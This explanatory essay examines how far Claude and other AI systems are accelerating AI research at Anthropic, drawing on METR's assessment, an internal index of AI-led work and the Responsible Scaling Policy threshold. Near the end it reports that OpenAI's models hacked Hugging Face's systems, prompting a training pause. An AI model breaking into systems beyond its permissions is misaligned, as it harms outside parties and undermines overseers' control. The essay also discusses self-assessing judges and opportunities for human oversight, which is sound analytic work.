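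Speeding up one step can also create a bottleneck at the next. Anthropic's staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. Claude also reviews code, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, people would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't speed up the next model by four years.

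### Research with a score and research without one

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

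AlphaEvolve did this kind of work for Gemini. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence that the models got much better at this task.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom and asked them how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's score alone and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two scores had been 60%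 and 80%, the people would have reached about 65% and the agents just over 79%.

The agents proposed and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Because the agents had a score to raise, they could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

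Claude's success is harder to measure on tasks that have no score to raise. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether each Claude Code session clearly completed the user's task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, the judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging. A successful session also shows only that Claude solved a problem somebody had given it, and Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

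Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

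The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the comparison favours the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at choosing next steps, but a laboratory that replaced its researchers' choices with Claude's would also lose many good ones.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, so the intern is far from an independent researcher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

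Humans still choose which problems to pursue, which is arguably the work that matters most. Anthropic counters that AI seldom advances through brilliant new ideas, and that researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Genewein and colleagues offer some support for this, since they attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But someone still has to decide which small changes to test, and better choices would save a great deal of computing time.

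### The work that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most here. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

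By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's help.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each one a level. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, the second copy may well make the same mistake.

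The index also leaves out speed, so the same index value can correspond to different rates of progress. Suppose the percentages were shares of working time, and Claude made the work it leads ten times faster and the next 64% twice as fast, with no change to the last 10%. The work as a whole would then be about 2.2 times faster. If the 64% became only 1.2 times faster, the overall speedup would be about 1.5 times.

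### Whether progress has sped up

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about how much AI increased their output. The median estimate was about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express reports that by October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated their own gain at around 12 times on average.

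METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered the new answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the company would be about twice as fast.

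METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found that progress had become roughly twice as fast. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and they measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After accounting for other sources of uncertainty, METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

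METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without the extra help from AI.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. With the public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, but the unreleased models make that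 much harder to argue.

The index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR studied only Anthropic, and other companies may have sped up by more or less.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

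METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the company's progress, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position might be expected to exaggerate its progress. The finding is a good reason to want outside checks even when a company's figures look modest.

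### What a doubling would mean

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for making more capable models safe, includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing before its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

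Cotra may be right, but METR's public figures aren't enough to tell. The confidence interval includes speed-ups well below 2. The policy also compares present progress with the fastest earlier rate, so the speed-up by its standard would be smaller if METR's baseline period was unusually slow.

A doubling would also not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, which would require progress to speed up with no growth in outside inputs. METR concluded that training compute had not started growing faster, but it was still growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If Anthropic had been unable to buy more chips, its progress might not have sped up at all.

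It also matters whether the pace doubles again. If AI doubles the pace only once, the company makes six years of progress in three years. If the pace doubles every year, it makes 2, 4 and then 8 years of progress, or 14 in total. Comparing one period with the next can't distinguish these cases. Cotra calculates that, by simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

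In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was probably too weak for this, though getting stronger. METR's later estimate makes that judgement less secure. METR also saw no evidence of a shortage of algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about such limits several times during the assessment and says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

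### A laboratory compared with a seed AI

Yudkowsky's seed AI would improve itself, whereas the improvement loop at Anthropic includes a model, the people who direct it, the computers it runs on and the evaluations of its work. If Claude finds a better way to choose training data, the copy that found it doesn't learn any better, because its weights stay the same. People have to test the method, decide to use it and finish training the next model. If that model is better at research, it may find the next improvement sooner.

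The current division of work resembles the stage on Yudkowsky's scale of who does the improving at which an AI does much of the programming while people supply nearly all the creative ideas. In May 2026, an Anthropic employee described the company's research in much the same way, saying that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster. Interviewees told METR that progress still comes mainly from people working with AI, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

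Claude also seems to need little knowledge of its own mind for this work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a short description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. A human engineer would have used the same kind of evidence, and none of it came from introspection.

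An AI that studies how its successor learns gains something like a self-model, because it finds out how systems of its own kind come to work as they do. That knowledge may be more useful for improving a training method than noticing a planted thought. But an equally capable model from another company could learn the same things from the same records. A laboratory could test whether being Claude helps with improving Claude by giving Claude and such a model the same research tasks and comparing the results. None of the published measurements includes this comparison.

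An AI's habits matter more when it helps write or select its successor's training data. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly already happening with models that reason at length before answering. Good problem-solving methods could then pass from one model to the next, and so could bad habits that evaluations missed.

The need to train a successor also gives people a chance to stop the process. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI that rewrote itself while running might use an improvement as soon as it found one, leaving no time for such a pause.
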